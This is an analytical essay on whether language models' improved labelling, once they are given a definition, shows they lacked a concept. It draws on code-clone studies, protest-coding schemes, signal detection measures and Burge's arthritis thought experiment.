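*CoPE* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which the CoPE model was trained on many policies that contradict one another, so that the same kind of text violates one and is acceptable under another. As in training with randomised option names, the model has to use the written policy to get the training answers right. Yet in tests by Paschalides and colleagues, giving CoPE the definition lowered its agreement with the labels on three of the four datasets. The labels may depart from the definitions, and the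 researchers recommend collecting human judgments on each criterion to help tell such cases from the model's mistakes.

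## What an improvement from a definition shows about understanding

Researchers often read a gain from a definition as a sign that the model had lacked the concept. When ChatGPT failed to call two programs clones but agreed that they solve the same problem, Khajezade and colleagues saw "a misconception in its understanding of code clones". Moumoula and colleagues concluded that models' understanding of clones "is narrow", because scores rose once the prompt described the relation they meant. The argument behind such conclusions has four steps:

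1. With only the concept's name in the prompt, the model gets many cases wrong.
2. With a definition in the prompt, it gets most of them right.
3. The definition must have supplied what the model was missing.
4. Therefore the model lacked the concept.

A mirror image of this argument starts from a definition that makes no difference:

1. The model does no better with a definition than without one.
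2. A model that lacked the concept would have done better.
3. Therefore the model already had the concept.

An improvement from a definition doesn't settle whether the model understood the concept, because the definition may help for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as making the model examine the cases more closely. GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) found almost as many of the harder clones when it analysed the programs in one step and answered in another as it did with the reworded question, although neither step explained what a clone is. This suggests that the model mostly didn't need to be told what the word means.

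Even when a gain does come from the definition, the model may already have had the concept. A definition helps only a reader who understands the words in it. Some definitions teach a new concept by combining familiar ones, so a child who can divide learns what a prime number is from one sentence. But "perform a similar task" helps only a model that can already tell when two programs perform similar tasks. A large gain from that phrase suggests that the model could compare tasks but hadn't connected the comparison with the word "clone".

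The mirror-image argument doesn't account for several reasons a definition might not help. The model may give more weight to a familiar name than to the definition, as in the label swaps. It may follow the definition but misread the cases. Corrections and new mistakes may also cancel out, as they nearly did on the toxicity datasets.

The definition may also be faulty. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of the codebook for political violence in Pakistan that traced some of a Llama model's errors to the codebook's wording. The definition of assassination requires that the killers deliberately target someone, but a clarification extends the label to bodies found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A model that follows the clarification will call an unexplained killing an assassination. The model also labeled many riots OTHER because the rule for OTHER is open-ended, although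 the entry for riots was not at fault. Adding such a codebook to the prompt could fail to improve accuracy no matter how well the model understood assassinations and riots.

### One word, four kinds of protest

The objection that does most damage to the four-step argument is that the name was ambiguous, so the definition only told the model which concept the researcher meant. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, show how ambiguous an ordinary word can be. They compared the definitions of protest in four codebooks: ACE, from a programme for extracting information from text; ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest; CAMEO; and the Crowd Counting Consortium. Here is how the four treat some doubtful cases:

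| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protests alone | No, requires "a large number" | No, requires three | Yes, by implication | Yes, no minimum |
| Protesters turn violent | Yes, includes riots | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No, unless there is a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
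| Hunger strike | No mention | No | Yes, as a subclass | No mention |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | No mention | Yes |

ACLED excludes all five kinds of event, and CAMEO includes the first four. Halterman and Keith don't think either is more accurate, since each suits a different purpose.

Suppose that a model's prior concept of a protest exactly matches ACLED's, and that a researcher scores it against CAMEO's labels on lone protesters, riots and strikes. With the name alone, the model gets every case wrong. With CAMEO's definition in the prompt, it could get every case right. By the four-step argument, it had no concept of a protest. Had the researcher tested the same model with ACLED's labels and definition, it would have been right from the start, the definition would have added nothing, and by the mirror-image argument it would have had the concept.

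Halterman and Keith distinguish three ways to specify a concept: giving only its name, adding a dictionary definition (a protest is a public, often organised, show of dissent), or writing a stipulative definition, which fixes a new meaning for one project. Competent speakers know roughly what a dictionary definition contains, so a model that needs one has missed something about the word. But no speaker could guess from the word "protest" that a project requires three participants, so an improvement from a stipulative definition is only weak evidence that the model misunderstands the word. The biggest improvements on political events came from definitions of this kind.

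Experts face the same uncertainty. In *Defining Protest and Protest Events*, protest researchers at the University of Wisconsin ask whether it is a protest when one person stands on a street corner with a "Black Lives Matter" sign, or when religious leaders call a press conference to demand police reform. These researchers know what a protest is, but they need a rule because the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't settle such cases.

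Halterman and Keith distinguish labelling errors of conceptualisation, which come from an incomplete definition, from errors of operationalisation, which come from applying a definition wrongly. They simulate a study in which peaceful protests raise some outcome by 1 unit and violent events lower it by 5. The human annotators never misapply their codebook, but one version of it doesn't mention violence, so annotators using that version label violent events as protests too. With the simulation's settings, about a quarter of the labelled protests would be violent, and protests as a whole would seem to lower the outcome by about 0.5. Making the language model more accurate can't fix this. By the four-step argument, these annotators would lack the concept of a protest, since a fuller definition would correct their labels.

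### A programmer who knows one sense of "clone"

An experienced programmer might have heard "clone" used only for copied code. If asked whether the Java and Python functions that add up squares are clones, she would say no. She would say no to almost every cross-language pair in a test, so she would miss nearly all the clones and raise no false alarms. If she were asked instead whether the programs in each pair perform a similar task, she would get nearly everything right.

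She satisfies all the premises of the four-step argument, but she already had the concept. Before anyone explained anything, she could have said that both functions add up squares. She was missing a fact about how some researchers use a word.

The programmer is only partly like the models, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't restrict the word "clone" to copied text, and it became strict only on harder programs. The name-only prompt also contained a hint, since it asked for clones "regardless of the programming language". A person who thought of clones as copies might guess from this that the questioner meant something else, because a Java program and a Python program share hardly a line.

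Ambiguity in the word "clone" explains the results of LLaMA2-Chat-7B (2023) even less well. It can explain why a model uses a broader or narrower sense of the word than intended, but LLaMA2 called nearly every simple pair a clone, and no sense of the word is that broad.

People who notice that a word is ambiguous can also ask what it means. According to Halterman and Keith, annotators in pilot rounds ask questions such as "Do labor strikes count?", which force a researcher to decide. A model may instead return a plausible label without any sign that the answer depends on an unstated choice, which they call silent failure. One could test for it by asking a model, before it labels anything, what the task name could mean and which cases would change under each meaning. A model that lists the rival meanings and sorts the cases correctly under each has the concepts, however it labels the cases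 when given only the task name.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The three ways to go wrong with the sum-of-squares pair, together with having no concept at all, give four explanations for a model's mistakes:

- No concept: the model has no rule that sorts the cases in anything like the intended way.
- Another concept: it attaches a workable rule to the name, but not the one the user means.
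- Poor application: it has the right rule and misjudges the cases.
- Definition ignored: it answers from the name and pays little attention to the definition.

The explanations can be true together. A model might have another concept and also ignore the definition that would correct it. Each still makes different predictions if it is the main cause of the errors:

| Test | No concept | Another concept | Poor application | Definition ignored |
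|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a plain definition | Gain only if the definition builds on familiar ideas | Large gain where the two concepts disagree | Little gain | Little gain |
| Ask for reasoning, without a definition | Little gain | Little gain, unless reasoning brings another sense to mind | Gain | Depends on the model's own concept |
| Replace names with placeholders, keep definitions | Little change | Little change, or a gain | Little change | Falls to chance |
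| Attach definitions to the wrong names | Follows the definitions as far as it can | Follows the definitions | Follows the definitions, with its usual mistakes | Keeps the names' usual meanings |
| Near-miss cases, with a definition | Close to guessing | Mostly right | Mistakes in both directions, more on harder cases | Same mistakes as without the definition |

The top row shows why we can conclude so little from a gain from a definition. The gain is evidence that the model is not applying the concept poorly or ignoring the definition, because neither would predict a large gain. But it does little to distinguish a model that has no concept from one that has a different concept, which is what the four-step argument is meant to do.

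Bayes' rule makes this precise. If someone starts with certain odds between two explanations, a result multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under each:

new odds = old odds × P(result | another concept) / P(result | no concept)

Suppose a definition produces a large gain with probability 0.9 if the model had a different concept and 0.6 if it had none. A large gain then moves even odds between these explanations to only 3 to 2 in favour of a different concept. If the probability is 0.1 when the model has the right concept but applies it poorly, the same gain moves even odds between poor application and a different concept to 9 to 1 against poor application. These probabilities are invented, but the ratio between the first two would have to be very different for a gain to show that the concept was missing.

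Near-miss cases best separate the explanations for the improvement, provided the prompt includes the definition. If that definition requires identical output, a programmer who has just learned the wider sense of "clone" would reject a buggy palindrome checker as a clone of a correct one, but a model that had only learned to answer yes more often would accept it.

### Where the findings fall

Most of the findings fit one of the explanations better than the others, but each has a rival reading:

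| Finding | Models | Best fit | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and a separate analysis step help about equally on hard clones (Moumoula and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023 | Another, stricter concept, with poor application | The model only became more lenient |
| Nearly every simple pair is a "clone" until the question changes (Moumoula and colleagues) | LLaMA2-Chat-7B, 2023 | No concept attached to the name | A habit of answering yes |
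| Mistakes increase with difficulty under one fixed question (Sun and colleagues) | o4-mini, 2025 | Poor application | Some labels are debatable |
| Correct definitions, then wrong classifications (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Seven models, 2024 to early 2025 | Poor application | Another concept, where the benchmark is contestable |
| Placeholder names do limited harm (He and colleagues) | Four small open models, 2024 or earlier | Any except definition ignored | The prompts still contained some original names |
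| Swapped names keep many of their usual meanings (Mishra and colleagues) | Small open models and Llama 3.3 70B, 2024 or earlier | Definition ignored | The codebook looked like a mistake |
| Most toxicity errors survive fuller prompts (Casanova and colleagues) | Nine models, early 2025 or earlier | Definition partly ignored | Some of the labels are wrong |

He and colleagues found that the same four models could do a task from its definition when a placeholder replaced the task's name, but did worse when the name was swapped for another, even with the definition in the prompt. The likeliest reading is that a model weighs the definition against the name, using the definition when the name is uninformative and following the name when the two conflict. Whether a model ignores a definition would then depend on the word as well as on the model, though the leftover names in He and colleagues' prompts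 leave some doubt about how large the effect is.

The clone studies that found gains from rewording include few near-miss cases. An analysis by Khajezade and colleagues gives some hint that ChatGPT applied the concept poorly. They looked at the non-clones that ChatGPT wrongly accepted as clones in both their Java and their Java–Ruby tests. These came from harder problems, where 3.5% of contestants' submissions passed, against 5.8% for the other problems. The code was also slightly more complex.

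### A definition that only changes how often the model says yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure that separates a greater willingness to say yes from a better ability to tell cases apart:

d′ = z(share of clones found) − z(share of non-clones called clones)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A model that can't tell clones from non-clones has a d′ of 0. If both kinds of case vary equally around their averages, as is usually assumed, d′ stays the same when a model only becomes stricter or more lenient.

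In the Java–Ruby results of Khajezade and colleagues, ChatGPT found 74.5% of the clones with the name-only question and wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-clones, which gives a d′ of roughly 2.4. With the question about identical problems, it found 97.7% and wrongly accepted about 25%, which gives roughly 2.7. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, a model that wrongly accepted 25% of the non-clones would have found about 96% of the clones. Saying yes more often can therefore account for about 21 of the 23 points by which recall rose.

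On the harder programs, LLaMA2 went from accepting nearly every pair to rejecting most, but its d′ rose only from about 0.3 to 0.5. On the simple programs, its d′ reached 1.9 with the reworded question, which shows that it could tell clones from non-clones. With the name alone, it had rejected so few pairs that its d′ can't be estimated with any confidence. It may already have had the ability, masked by a tendency to say yes. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on the harder programs can't be assessed with d′ either, because it raised almost no false alarms with either question.

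A control prompt could test whether a definition helps through its meaning or only by making the model more willing to answer yes. It would contain no definition and just tell the model to answer yes when in doubt. If this produced the same gain as the definition, the definition's content would have added nothing. Neither Moumoula and colleagues nor Khajezade and colleagues ran such a control.

For some words, though, the cut-off is much of the concept. Two people may rank the same comments from friendly to vicious in the same order and disagree only about where "toxic" begins. A definition that moves a model's cut-off to the right place has taught it what the user means, even if its ranking hasn't changed. This may partly explain the toxicity results of Casanova and colleagues, in which accuracy rose a little but the ranking didn't improve. It is harder to say the same about clones, where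 the task is to judge whether two programs solve the same problem, and a more lenient model just accepts more pairs that don't.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

A correction can improve someone's answers whether they lack a concept or have an incomplete grasp of it. In *Individualism and the mental*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years. The patient knows that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that there are several kinds. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

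The patient gets a case wrong, hears a definition and then gets it right. The four-step argument implies that he had no concept of arthritis until he saw the doctor. But he already had many true beliefs about arthritis, and his fear that it had spread only makes sense as a fear about arthritis. He also treats the doctor's definition as a correction, instead of replying that he was right by his own meaning of the word.

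Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same man, with the same body, experiences and habits of speech, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatic ailments as well. There the man's word doesn't mean arthritis, so he has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he says about his thigh may be true. Because nothing inside the man is different, Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how the community uses its words.

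Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, writes that Burge's arguments convinced most philosophers that people can have thoughts involving a concept they haven't mastered. But McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the example doesn't come close to showing what its proponents say it does, though he too describes the patient as having a "less than perfect grasp" of the concept. A critic could also say that the patient had a private concept that covers thighs, which made his statement true, and that he is like the programmer with her own sense of "clone". On either view the patient had a concept, and the dispute is over whether he partly grasped the shared one or fully grasped another.

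The example suggests that a model with an incomplete grasp of a concept should apply it correctly in many cases and make errors in a limited area, like the patient's mistake about his thigh. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to fit this pattern somewhat, since it handled simple cross-language clones almost perfectly but became too strict on complex ones. LLaMA2 does not fit it, because it answered yes to almost everything.

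The comparison is limited because the doctor reports what the word already means, as a dictionary would. A definition in a prompt often sets a project's own rule instead, such as ACLED's minimum of three people, and a model that didn't know the rule hasn't misunderstood the word "protest". Whether a gain shows an incomplete grasp therefore depends on which kind of definition produced it, and researchers could test the two kinds separately. If the dictionary entry alone corrects most of the errors, the model had an incomplete grasp of the ordinary word. If the errors go away only when the prompt includes the project's rules, the model lacked information that nobody could have known from the word alone.

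### Rules that someone has to restate

One objection is that a person who understands a rule can apply it to new cases without having it repeated. A patient who learns that thighs don't get arthritis won't need to hear it again next month. A pupil who can do long division only while the steps are on the board hasn't learned it. On this view, a model that needs the definition of a clone in every new prompt is following instructions and hasn't grasped the concept.

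But human annotators also work from written instructions. As He and colleagues point out, codebooks are expensive to use because annotators need training and researchers have to check that they agree. The CAMEO scheme took three to six people about six months to write. Halterman and Keith consider it a mistake for experts to label texts from their own idea of a concept. Their practical test of a codebook is whether two experts, working separately with only the codebook, would agree almost perfectly. An annotator who moves from ACLED's project to CAMEO's has to read a new definition of a protest, but we wouldn't conclude that she hadn't understood the word.

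The reply still has some force, because annotators consult the codebook constantly in the first week but rarely in the second month, and they learn how it applies to cases it doesn't mention. A chat model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't build up this experience unless someone puts it in the prompt or trains the model further. But forgetting a rule between conversations is a failure of memory rather than understanding. A person with amnesia who had to read the rules of chess before every game could still play well, and would understand the rules while playing.

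The evidence is mixed on whether a model given a rule can extend it to a setting the rule doesn't mention. The question about similar tasks names no programming language, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo did about equally well with it on all ten pairings with Java, so the rule didn't need restating for Go or Rust. Small models did much worse with the elephant rule, which they had to combine with every other definition in the codebook. A direct test would define a clone with Java and Python examples and then ask, without repeating the definition, about database queries or spreadsheet formulas that do the same job.
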